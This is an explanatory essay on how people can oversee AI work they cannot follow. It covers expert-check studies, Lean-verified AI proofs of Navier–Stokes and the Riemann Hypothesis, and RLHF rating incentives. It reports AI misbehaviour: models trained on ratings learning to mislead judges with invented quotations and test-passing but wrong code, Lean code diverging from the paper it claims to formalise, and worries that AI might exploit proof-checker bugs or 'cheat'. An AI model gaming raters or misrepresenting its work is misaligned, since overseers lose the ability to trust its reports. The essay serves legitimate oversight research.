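Yue and colleagues could make their comparison because they had a copy of each model from before reinforcement learning. The AlphaGo developers could tell what each part contributed because they had removed the parts one at a time. Outsiders can rarely do either with the leading language models of 2026, because the developers don't publish most details of the training, including the data, the amount of reinforcement learning and the rewards.

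When such a model produces a proof that mathematicians hadn't found, there are several possible explanations. The model may have combined results from papers that no one person had read. Reinforcement learning may have taught it a new method, or made a rare success common. The developers may have generated thousands of attempts and kept the one that passed a check. Some of the demonstrations it learned from may have come from other models, since developers also train on model output. Such a proof shows what the whole system can do, but it can't be credited to imitation or reinforcement learning alone.

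The difference matters to an overseer because a model that mostly imitates will tend to use steps that some expert would recognise, while training mainly on results doesn't favour such steps. If she doesn't know how much the training relied on imitation and how much on results, she can't assume that an expert in the field could follow the model's work.

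## How far a non-expert can check expert work

Most people can't check expert work, even when no AI is involved. *GPQA* (Rein et al., 2023), a test built for AI systems, also measured how well skilled people do outside their own fields.

People who had doctorates in biology, physics or chemistry, or were studying for them, were hired to write 448 multiple-choice questions with four options each. An expert in the same field tried each question and suggested improvements, the writer revised it, and a second expert tried the new version. Then three people with similar training in other fields tried it. They could search the web freely but could not ask an AI assistant, and they spent more than half an hour per question on average.

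The experts answered 65 per cent correctly, or 74 per cent if one discounts clear mistakes that they recognised afterwards. The non-experts managed 34 per cent, when blind guessing would have scored 25. If someone knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, her expected score is

k + (1 − k)/4

A score of 34 per cent gives k = 0.12, and a score of 65 per cent gives k = 0.53. So, after correcting for guessing, clever people with a search engine and half an hour per question worked out about one answer in eight.

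The right answer was always among those they saw, so they only had to recognise it, much as a checker does. But they saw no reasoning, whereas an overseer can usually ask a model to explain its answer. The explanation could help her, though a wrong answer can also come with a persuasive one.

Models have since passed the experts. *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for OpenAI's leading model in September 2026, gives the model's score as 96.0 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions chosen because experts could answer them and most non-experts couldn't. OpenAI reported the score itself, and the experts' 65 per cent is for the full set, so the comparison is rough. A score of 96 per cent means about eight answers are wrong. A chemist who had to approve the physics answers would have little chance of picking out the wrong ones.

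### When checking is easier than producing

Judging work is often much easier than doing it. Leike (2023) called this a very general principle in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk he gave while leading alignment research at OpenAI. For example, people can tell who is winning a match they couldn't play in or choose a phone they couldn't build.

The factorisation problem in Yudkowsky's list of primes is an extreme case. Finding very large primes from their product is practically impossible, but *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) points out that checking a proposed answer takes a split second. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* adds crosswords to the sudoku example, and notes that anyone can quickly see whether a website works, even if it took engineers years to build. In searches for obscure facts, *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric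 Verification* (2025) found that AI systems usually needed fewer steps to confirm a proposed answer than to find one, and that the difference grew as the tasks got harder.

In the clearest of these cases, someone can list in advance a few conditions that a good answer must meet, and anyone can test them. Professional judgment rarely comes with such a list. Suppose flu cases in a town start at 10 and at first double every week. In one model of the outbreak, the doubling continues, and in another, cases level off at 10,000. After five weeks the first model gives 320 cases and the second 310, so the data fit both. After twelve weeks they give about 41,000 and 8,000. Rechecking the algebra won't show which model is right, so choosing between them in week five takes knowledge of how flu spreads.

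*Ascertaining Learning* (2026), a paper about AI in university mathematics, argues that checking can require nearly all the competence needed to do the work. It may require more, because a plausible error is harder to catch than to avoid. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), a paper about handing research over to AI systems, makes a similar argument about statistics. To check an analysis, a person has to work out what it should have done and then compare each step with that, whereas someone who does the analysis herself gains this understanding along the way.

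To check a research plan, a person has to know which experiment would settle the question. The main fault in a medical judgment may be that the doctor never considered a particular illness, and nothing in her notes will point to it.

A security review is also hard because trying a website can show that it works, but it is secure only if nothing an attacker could do would break it. A form that accepts ten lower-case letters has about 140 trillion possible inputs, and testing a million of them a second would take four and a half years for that form alone. A reviewer therefore has to reason about the code. The programmer could have chosen methods that are easy to reason about, but the reviewer has to work with whatever methods the programmer used.

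Confirming a flaw is much easier than ruling flaws out. Leike makes this point about bugs. If somebody shows you the line and the input that breaks it, you can check the claim quickly, even if you would never have found the bug yourself. He hopes AI critics can find such flaws.

There is some evidence that checking is easier than solving, even in difficult mathematics. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), language models wrote solutions to hard open-ended problems and then judged their own steps. They judged a larger share of the steps correctly than they had written correctly. This is a low standard, because a model that approved every step would score the same on both, but the models must have caught some errors to exceed it. They also had the ability to write the solutions, which a non-expert overseer lacks.

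A larger disagreement about AI may come from different views of how easy it is to check work in general. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth guesses that Christiano thinks checking solutions is generally easy, and that many of their other differences follow from this one. If checking is easy, people can give difficult problems to AI systems and keep the good answers. A defender of this view can add that an overseer doesn't have to judge everything, because she can reject whatever is unclear and ask for something clearer. But that protects her only if bad work looks unclear to her, and it means giving up good work that she can't follow.

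### Why a check fails

The non-experts in GPQA lacked background knowledge that other people had. A non-expert could acquire it by asking one of those people or by studying the subject for a few years.

A checker who understands every line of a piece of work may still not have time to check all of it. A programmer who reviews 200 lines an hour will need 500 hours to review a program of 100,000 lines. Ten programmers could do it in 50 hours each, provided somebody also checks how the parts fit together. Checking a random sample takes less time and works well for common faults. If one part in a hundred is bad, a random sample of a hundred parts will include at least one bad part about 63 per cent of the time. But if there is a single serious fault, in one part out of a thousand, a sample of that size will miss it nine times out of ten.

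A third possibility is that the work depends on a concept that no person has yet. A seventeenth-century astronomer given the design for a satellite navigation system might follow the geometry, but not the correction for clocks that run at a different speed in orbit, which comes from the theory of relativity. He couldn't hire anyone who understood it, and if he divided the design among his colleagues, one of them would get stuck at the same point. Unless someone taught him the theory, he could only test the design without understanding it, by building the system and seeing whether it gave the right position. In mathematics, a proof checker can sometimes provide this kind of test.

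Shortening expert work doesn't give a non-expert the knowledge needed to check it. A patient who gets a one-page summary instead of a twenty-page report still doesn't know any pharmacology, and the summary may leave out the detail that a pharmacist would have objected to. Ordinary overseers fall short of experts mostly because they lack knowledge and the work is long, so money, time and good organisation can close much of the gap, but these help far less when the work relies on a concept that nobody has.

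### How well people judge AI answers

Several studies have asked people to judge AI answers on subjects they don't know well, often medical advice. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, had an older language model answer 150 questions from an online health service. Based on grades from four physicians, the researchers classed 44 per cent of the answers as low in accuracy. In three experiments with 300 lay participants in total, people rated these answers about as valid and trustworthy as doctors' answers. Some of the low-accuracy answers may have been doubtful rather than wrong, because an answer could be classed as low if most of the physicians marked it only "maybe" accurate.

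Laypeople did better in a more recent survey. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people 15 chatbot conversations about complaints such as heartburn, rashes and chest pain. On average, 75 per cent of participants agreed that correct advice was accurate, and 23 per cent agreed that wrong advice was. They caught the error about heartburn most often, with 11 per cent believing it, while 36 per cent believed the wrong advice about a headache with disturbed vision. This may be because people judge best where they have some experience, but the survey included only five pieces of wrong advice. Denecke and Gabarron also decided which advice was wrong without a clinician, and they created the errors deliberately, which may have made them easier to spot than a model's natural mistakes.

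Even so, suppose a patient does that well with a model that is right 95 per cent of the time. The table shows the results for 1,000 answers.

| | She accepts it | She doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers (950) | 714 | 236 |
| Wrong answers (50) | 11 | 39 |

Only 1.6 per cent of the answers she accepts are wrong, an improvement on 5 per cent. But she also rejects a quarter of the correct answers, and 86 per cent of the answers she rejects are correct. As the model improves, a larger share of her rejections will be mistaken. Eventually she may reasonably stop checking, and then she will miss the remaining errors.

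People also overestimate how well they can check. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), participants' confidence in their ability to verify solutions was 32 percentage points higher than their actual ability to identify wrong ones. This overconfidence can keep people from realizing that they need an expert, which makes them unlikely to pay for one.

### What people who know the subject can find

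Experts can still find serious faults in the work of recent models. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took research questions from two AI papers that weren't yet public. They gave each question to an agent, a program in which a language model works through a long task with little human help. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for running the model, further credits for experiments and full web access to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers.

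The reviewers confidently rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, run hundreds of experiments and started with ideas much like the authors' own. But they had tested those ideas on small artificial or hand-picked datasets and given up on them too early. One agent tried a few ways of detecting a problem from a model's internal workings, found that they failed, and concluded that no such method could work. One reviewer called this "a huge leap". Both reviewers also found the papers very hard to read.

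The agents also had access to AI reviewers, which noticed many of the same faults. But the reviewers listed the fatal faults alongside many minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. The agents' own reviewing program never recommended acceptance. Since both papers were bad, this doesn't show whether it could have recognised a good one.

The study covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them. They might also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues argue that the papers were bad enough for this not to matter. The result is encouraging for oversight, but these reviewers were unusually well qualified because they had already spent months on the same question, and the papers they judged were worse than their own work.

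Ordinary expert review is much less dependable. Kirgis and colleagues report that the NeurIPS conference twice had two committees judge the same papers, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, with errors planted in some of the ratings. They caught 44 per cent of the errors and objected to 10 per cent of the correct ratings. They caught 40 per cent of the false negatives and 51 per cent of the false positives, perhaps because omissions are harder to notice.

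### Supervising experts without following them

People have always relied on experts whose work they can't judge. Leike mentions company managers, who have to assess everyone else's work to decide how to allocate money. They usually do this indirectly, through track records, credentials, liability, second opinions and outcomes. All of these methods apply to AI systems to some extent.

A model's track record can be much longer than a person's. If a model does 300 randomly chosen tasks without an error, one can be about 95 per cent confident that its error rate on such tasks is below 1 per cent. But somebody has to know which answers were right, and the record is weak evidence about other kinds of task or the next version of the model.

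*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn from an AI assistant's track record. Participants answered tricky questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an assistant that argued for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the assistant was always right, always wrong or right half the time. The fifth tested how much participants still trusted it.

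| | Assistant had always been right | Assistant had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People learned the right answer after each conversation | 67% persuaded | 21% persuaded |
| They didn't | 38% persuaded | 48% persuaded |

Without feedback, an assistant that had been wrong every time was as persuasive as one that had been right every time. (Jones and colleagues don't treat the 10-point difference in its favour as real.) With feedback, people adjusted, mainly by losing trust in bad assistants, since they had initially trusted all of them. They also trusted AI advisers more than human ones, by 83 per cent to 65. The questions were deliberately hard to answer by intuition, and participants weren't supposed to look anything up, so people may do better when they can look things up. But an overseer outside her own field is in much the same position as participants who got no feedback.

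Credentials are useful because a person who passes a demanding exam can usually do related tasks too, but this doesn't hold for AI models. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94.6 per cent on GPQA Diamond by OpenAI's figures, far above the human experts. But when Kirgis and colleagues gave it one of their two research questions, it made many of the same mistakes as Claude Opus 4.8 and contributed nothing new. Writing style is no longer a reliable sign of ability either. In Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*, the mathematician Terence Tao says that terrible mathematicians used to be easy to recognise because they wrote badly, but that AI "has broken that signal".

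A tax lawyer who gives careless advice can lose money, her licence and her reputation, so she has reasons to be careful even when her client doesn't understand the work. A model has none of these to lose, but courts can make the company that supplies or uses it pay for the damage, which gives the company a reason to have experts check the work first. However, a client can claim only for a fault that somebody has found, and proving the fault usually takes another expert.

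The bakery owner can still get a second opinion from a human lawyer, though it costs some of the money she hoped to save. Asking another model is cheaper but gives her less information. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of three models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.77, while the usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. Three such models count as about 1.2 independent opinions under the formula for effective votes, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 count as about 2.1.

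*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that when two models both got a four-option question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. Using better models may not reduce this overlap, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as their abilities improve. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), AI judges generally agreed with specialists about which tool gave the best answers but ranked the others quite differently. The rankings from a panel of AI judges had almost no correlation with the specialists' rankings (−0.07).

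An audience member at Leike's talk said he deals with claims about quantum gravity by getting two physicists to argue. That works because each physicist may know something the other has missed. Two copies of one model have learned the same things, so they are less likely to correct each other.

Outcomes are the most reliable test when they are quick and clear. A non-expert can see that a chess program won without understanding its strategy. Leike doubts that people have a good way of telling which economic policies are good, and many professional decisions are similarly hard to judge. A patient may get better in spite of the treatment, and a flawed tax plan may look fine until an audit years later.

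A delay in finding a mistake matters more when many people rely on the same model. Suppose a lawyer misreads a tax rule, advises 40 clients a year on it, and learns of the mistake after three years. She will have misadvised 120 people. A model that makes the same mistake with 40,000 clients a year will have misadvised 120,000 in the same time. Its developers can then correct every copy at once, which no one can do for a whole profession, but the clients will already have filed their returns.

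## Mathematical proofs that are verified but not understood

The best experts face a comprehension gap when a model produces correct work that none of them can follow. In most fields they couldn't tell such work from nonsense, but in mathematics a computer can confirm that a proof is correct while mathematicians are still struggling to read it. This happened in the autumn of 2026 with two of the most famous problems in mathematics, though the models involved hadn't learned by imitation alone.

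### How Lean checks a proof

A formal proof includes every step, even those that an ordinary proof leaves for its readers to fill in, so a program can check that each step follows from earlier ones. Lean is the best-known language for writing formal proofs. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), Leonardo de Moura developed the first version in 2013 as a Microsoft project for proving that computer code is correct.

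Here is a complete Lean proof that 10 is even:

```lean
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k
theorem ten_is_even : IsEven 10 := ⟨5, rfl⟩
```

The first line defines a whole number n as even if n = 2 × k for some whole number k. In the second line, the statement comes before := and the proof comes after it. The proof uses 5 as the value of k, and "rfl" stands for the claim that the two sides of the equation evaluate to the same number. To check this, Lean replaces "IsEven 10" with its definition, puts 5 in place of k, works out 2 × 5 and compares the result with 10. Lean would have rejected the proof if it had used 6.

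In longer proofs, the author can write shortcuts, such as an instruction to simplify an expression, and Lean expands them into elementary steps. A small program called the kernel then checks every step. The kernel should reject a bad step whether the author is a careless student or a language model.

The kernel can have bugs too. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that versions of the kernel exist in several programming languages, since a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. Lean can export the elementary steps of a proof to a file, which anyone can check with the other versions.

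Writing formal proofs used to be slow. The mathematician Floris van Doorn says in Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* that formalising a one-page textbook proof takes days or weeks, even when Lean already includes all the concepts. AI systems can now write formal proofs of research results.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Engineers use them every day, but mathematicians didn't know whether a smooth flow always stays smooth. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its Millennium Prize Problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for a solution.

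On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that the equations can break down. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours and produced around 130 billion tokens. At OpenAI's public prices, that would cost roughly $6 million to $10 million.

The output was a 166-page paper and a separate proof in Lean. Lean accepted the code, and mathematicians generally believe the result. But James Maynard of Oxford told NPR that it had been very hard to extract any human understanding from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complained that the paper doesn't explain which parts are important and which are routine. He thought it could help the field after serious rewriting, but said that for now it "doesn't teach us much".

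### When the paper and the code differ

*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that the Lean code is not a translation of the corresponding paper, so Lean's check of the code doesn't establish that the paper is right.

They first demonstrated the problem with the simple theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They wrote a wrong proof that factorises this expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. They then asked GPT-6 Astra to write the argument in Lean. It produced a proof with the right factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it. The code proves the theorem, but the argument they started with is still wrong.

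OpenAI's paper and code also differ. One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest theorem in the code needs m + 5, so it is weaker than the lemma. The code also replaces the paper's bound on the effect of pressure with a different one, proved by a different argument.

Bastounis and colleagues explain how this can happen. The AI system revises its code until Lean accepts a proof of the final theorem, but nothing in that process checks whether the code still follows the paper. If the paper contains a mistake, the system has to depart from it to succeed.

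The study doesn't claim that OpenAI's paper is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. So the discovery gives little reason to doubt the theorem. It matters more to people trying to understand the theorem, because the argument in the paper isn't the one Lean checked.

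Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program could translate mathematical writing faithfully in every case, because resolving its ambiguities can be harder than any given computational problem. People can still compare one paper with one set of code. Bastounis and colleagues did this, using GPT-6 Astra to help identify the differences, and found it very time-consuming.

### The Riemann Hypothesis

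The Riemann Hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about how the prime numbers are distributed. It concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which are the inputs at which the function equals 0. Some of the zeros are the negative even numbers, and the hypothesis says that all the others are complex numbers with a real part of 1/2.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. He posted a four-page note about the discovery and linked to Lean code, but did not post a conventional proof. Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* puts the code at 17.4 million lines. A person reading 200 lines an hour would need 87,000 hours to read it, or more than 40 working years. Alpöge later told people that the 250,000 pages many reports gave as the length of a readable version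 was a joke.

The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the communities behind Lean and its shared mathematics library, Mathlib, expressed "full confidence" in the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent checkers had accepted it. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes his own check of all 175,187 files, which also covers a more general version of the hypothesis. He found that the proof assumes only Lean's three standard axioms. A second, independently written kernel checked the 1,484,729 definitions, theorems and other declarations the results depend on and found no errors.

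By early December, mathematicians had verified the Claude-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis but not understood it. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports Maynard's remark that no human yet fully understands it, and says the Clay Institute hasn't decided whether to award its prize. The prize rules, according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, require publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide to the proof with help from several AI models. The guide's second version, dated 22 November, still relies on 13 hypotheses that it doesn't prove.

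Alpöge chose the direction, which was to combine two ideas that already worked together in a simpler setting, but he writes in his note that "Claude far outpaced me". This was partly because the proof uses a field in which he says he has little mastery, so specialists in that field may be able to follow those parts. The mathematician Filippo Nuccio said that the proof seems to contain practically all the number theory of the past 50 years. That would make it an extreme case of combining what different specialists know.

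But Alpöge also describes steps whose ideas surprised him. The argument uses a chain of constructions, and Claude proposed lengthening the chain as the range of numbers under study grows. Alpöge expects this to astonish other mathematicians. If they agree that the idea is surprising, the model did more than collect known results, but so far that judgment is mostly Alpöge's, and he works for the company that made the model.

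A rival proof, written without AI, appeared on the same day in a 940-page manuscript by Alessandro Masullo. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quotes a news report in which Brian Conrad of Stanford, who supervised Masullo's doctorate, calls the proof credible. But it is incomplete, and Superinteressante reports that many specialists prefer to wait because an earlier attempt by Masullo failed. Masullo can explain his argument, which Alpöge can't fully do, but mathematicians are so far confident only in Alpöge's proof. Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand.

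### What people still have to judge

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but people have to decide whether the statement means what they intended. If the definition of an even number mistakenly said n = 1 × k instead of n = 2 × k, every number would count as even, and Lean would accept a proof that 7 is even. Real mistakes can be harder to see. For example, Lean's ordinary whole numbers don't include negative ones, so 2 − 5 comes out as 0, and a formula copied from a textbook can change meaning without warning.

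This was easier than usual for the Riemann Hypothesis because people had already written the statement. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that produced the statement, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted for Mathlib. After the announcement, the Lean and Mathlib communities put the statement in a separate file and used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. People had to understand the statement and the definitions behind it, while computers could check the millions of lines of proof.

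A theorem about a new idea may rest on definitions that the AI system wrote, perhaps hundreds of them. To know what the theorem says, overseers would then have to understand every definition that affects its meaning, though they would not need to understand why it is true.

People also have to judge whether the checker is sound. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and that the number of bugs people found in Lean's kernel and other checkers spiked briefly. Some people worried that an AI system might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner, who works on Lean, hasn't seen a system do this without being asked to. But the worry is reasonable, since the mathematician Terence Tao told Live Science that AI systems with a goal "will cheat like crazy" to achieve it.

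Independent checkers protect against a bug in any one program, but a flaw in Lean's logic could make them all accept a false proof. Breitner therefore built a checker called con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a proof of anything false. That guarantee assumes that set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is sound. The Lean and Mathlib communities ran con-leche and a similar checker on the Riemann proof, among others. They ran the checks on an exported file so that malicious code hidden in the original couldn't interfere. After these checks, a false result would require an unusual failure, such as a mistake in the statement that all the experts missed.

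### What a proof without comprehension lacks

Besides finding a proof, a mathematician who spends years on a problem learns which approaches fail and why, and which steps are difficult. This knowledge shapes how she explains the proof, even if she doesn't write it all down. Superinteressante reports that Tao calls it the "penumbra" of a proof and thinks a machine's proof can pass every check and still lack it.

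OpenAI's agents produced about 780 million tokens for every page of the Navier–Stokes paper. Some of that text may record useful failures, but readers of the paper don't learn about them.

In a talk at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao divided mathematical work into five stages. Mathematicians find a proof, check it and explain it, and then others digest it and build it into their theories and teaching. He said AI and Lean speed up the first two stages but can't do the other three by themselves.

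Mathematicians often care more about the later stages than about the answer. Tristan Buckmaster, who was working on Navier–Stokes with Alpöge when OpenAI announced its proof, told NPR that deeper insight into the equations could provide new tools for understanding complicated flows, which could lead to better models of turbulence. Merely knowing that the equations can break down doesn't provide those tools.

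Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a slightly different equation also breaks down. An engineer who understands the proof may see at once which step would change, but one who has only the verified code must ask for a new proof and may not know whether the new question is easy or impossible.

People who only want to use a theorem lose much less by not understanding its proof. Mathematicians have proved many results on the assumption that the Riemann Hypothesis is true, and if a proof of it were verified, they could drop the assumption without reading the proof. Whether an overseer needs to understand the work therefore depends on what she wants to do with it. She can rely on the exact statement without understanding the argument, but adapting the argument to a new case is then much harder.

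### How much of the difficulty is bad writing

A proof may be hard to read because the ideas are beyond its readers or because the writing is bad. There is good evidence that some AI proofs are much more complicated than necessary. In October 2026, OpenAI published a 49-page proof of a weaker relative of the Riemann Hypothesis. Superinteressante reports that a few weeks later Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said he could condense the argument to half a page. He had already called the papers on this result horribly written and said any mathematics journal would reject them at once.

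Half a page is about 1 per cent of the original length. A summary that short probably assumes a reader who knows the field well, and it can leave out details that a proof needs. Still, if an expert can state the argument that briefly, most of the difficulty wasn't in the ideas.

The Riemann proof has shrunk too. Rubinstein reports that on 25 November, five days after Alpöge's announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to produce a version that proves the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, down from 17.4 million. They also posted a more readable version of about 300,000 lines. Alpöge had admitted that his code was "full of garbage", and he expects the argument itself to become much simpler. The original's length is therefore a poor measure of the proof's depth.

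A shorter proof isn't always easier to understand, since it may just pack more into each line. Radziwiłł could condense the 49-page argument because he had understood it first. No one has yet reported doing the same for the whole Riemann proof, but people have had only a few weeks with it, and mathematicians can take years to absorb an important human proof. The evidence shows a current gap in comprehension, not a permanent limit on what mathematicians can understand.

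Some reports of incomprehension are weaker evidence than they sound. Youness Lamzouri, of the University of Lorraine, gave up on a related paper by Claude after two hours and said that it wasn't human, but two hours is a short time to spend on even a well-written research paper.

Mathematicians are also using AI to read AI proofs. Bryce Kerr of the University of New South Wales first asks a model to explain the new ideas and overall plan, then tries to fill in the details himself. This may save a lot of time, and developers might also train models to write more readably. But Kerr is right to fill in the details himself, because a clear explanation may describe a different argument from the one that Lean checked, as the mismatch in the Navier–Stokes proof shows.

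### Earlier proofs that nobody could follow whole

Long before language models, mathematicians relied on proofs they couldn't read in full. In 1976, they used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Live Science recounts that they broke the problem into thousands of small cases and wrote programs to check them. No one wanted to check the cases by hand, but the mathematicians had designed the argument and knew why the cases were enough. In the Riemann proof, by contrast, Claude also supplied parts of the argument that Alpöge doesn't fully understand.

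Long human proofs can also be too much for one person to understand. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London told Live Science that some papers have 20 authors who each understand only one part. Those authors can at least answer questions about their own parts. The Riemann proof may be similar if specialists can each follow a different piece of it, but nobody has yet shown that they can.

In some cases, checking a proof has helped people understand it. Quanta Magazine (2021) describes how Peter Scholze, one of the world's leading mathematicians, completed a proof so complicated that he wasn't sure it was right, and asked whether it could be put into Lean. A team led by Johan Commelin verified the proof and also simplified it, though according to slides from the Lean FRO (2026), the non-profit that develops Lean, they never fully understood it. Lean immediately flagged changes that broke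 something, so the team could safely experiment with an argument they only partly grasped.

### Why few other fields can do this

Software comes closest to mathematics. The Lean FRO also reports that Microsoft researchers use Lean to verify cryptographic code that is in use. Cryptography suits this method because people can write down exactly what a program should compute. That is much harder for a program meant to be pleasant to use or to respond sensibly to whatever its users type.

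Even in mathematics, a proof checker helps outsiders only if they can see the proof. On 26 October, OpenAI said that its model had solved part of another Millennium Prize Problem by proving that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe particles, has a sound mathematical basis. But OpenAI kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it, so other mathematicians could not confirm the claim.

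In medicine and law, the first difficulty is stating formally what a program should verify. A program could check the arithmetic in the bakery owner's tax plan, and perhaps whether the plan follows from a particular reading of the rules. But nobody can formally define a plan that a court will accept and that she won't regret.

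## What the gap does under different training signals

When no program can check a piece of work, developers can still train a model to imitate people who do it well, or to produce answers that people rate highly. A comprehension gap does much more damage when the model is trained on ratings.

Under pure imitation, nobody scores what the model writes. If it is trained on tax lawyers' answers, its loss depends only on how well it predicts them, whether or not anyone at the developer could follow them. Disguising a mistake doesn't reduce the loss either, because if the lawyers would have made it openly, a disguised version is a worse prediction. The gap starts to matter when someone who asked for tax advice, such as a bakery owner, has to decide whether to act on it.

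People who can't follow the work may still influence the training by choosing the demonstrations. A manager who picks the most convincing of the lawyers' answers is in effect rating them. But he can only pick from what the lawyers wrote, while a model that learns from ratings can try answers no lawyer would have given.

### Training on what raters believe

Training on ratings usually means reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People score or compare a model's answers, and when they can't tell whether an answer is right, they can only reward it for seeming right. A second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their judgments. Training then makes the first model more likely to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

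Suppose raters approve every correct answer. They catch 90 per cent of plain errors, such as a sum that doesn't add up, but only 20 per cent of subtle ones, such as a tax relief that ended last year. If a model is right with probability p and raters catch a share c of its errors, then

approval = p + (1 − p)(1 − c)

| | Right | Wrong but approved | Total approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with plain errors | 60% | 4% | 64% |
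| Model with subtle errors | 50% | 40% | 90% |

Training favours the second model, although it is less accurate. The first model would have to be right 89 per cent of the time to earn as much approval.

Training encourages changes that raise an answer's chance of approval. With the same numbers, correcting a plain error raises that chance from 10 to 100 per cent. Making the error subtle instead raises it to 80 per cent, and may be much easier. Correcting the subtle error then adds only 20 points. If the raters also rejected a quarter of correct answers, a correct answer's chance of approval would be 75 per cent, lower than a subtle error's, and training would push the model from correct answers towards subtle errors.

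This can happen without the model intending to deceive anyone, but it requires a large gap between what the raters can judge and what the work demands. If the raters caught more than 72 per cent of subtle errors, they would rate the more accurate model higher. A verifiable reward avoids the problem to the extent that its check covers both kinds of error.

### Evidence that ratings reward persuasion

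*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on this, though its results are disputed. Small language models did two kinds of task. In one, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a short program.

The researchers used two reward models for the questions. One was trained on people's judgments of such arguments, and the other on the general preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare AI answers. For the programs, they rewarded code that passed the problem's two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

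They then hired 35 people to judge answers and ten students with programming experience to judge programs. The judges had three minutes for each answer and ten minutes for each program. They earned more for correct judgments, and they didn't know whether an output came from before or after the training.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
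|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed. When answering questions, they became better at backing wrong answers with invented quotations and consistent arguments. Their wrong programs became harder to read and often passed every test the judges wrote. One program passed all its judge's tests but only 27 per cent of the full set. The original model's attempt passed 58 per cent of the full set but failed the first test its judge tried. The judges spent slightly longer on the programs written after training and still made more mistakes.

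In late 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argued in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* that much of this experiment's effect may come from bugs in the training set-up. They found in the code that the reward models never received the passage the question was about, so they could reward correct answers only by luck. The model in training received only the first few hundred tokens, which by GPT-4o's estimate left out the information needed to answer in about 87 per cent of cases. When they reran the training, the model learned to give the same letter as its answer about 98 per cent of the time, and to argue for it.

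Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with a newer model and let both that model and the reward model read the whole passage. The new model's accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. When they kept the new model but went back to shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They reran only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the study with human judges. They accept that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people, but doubt that this experiment shows how strong the effect is in ordinary training.

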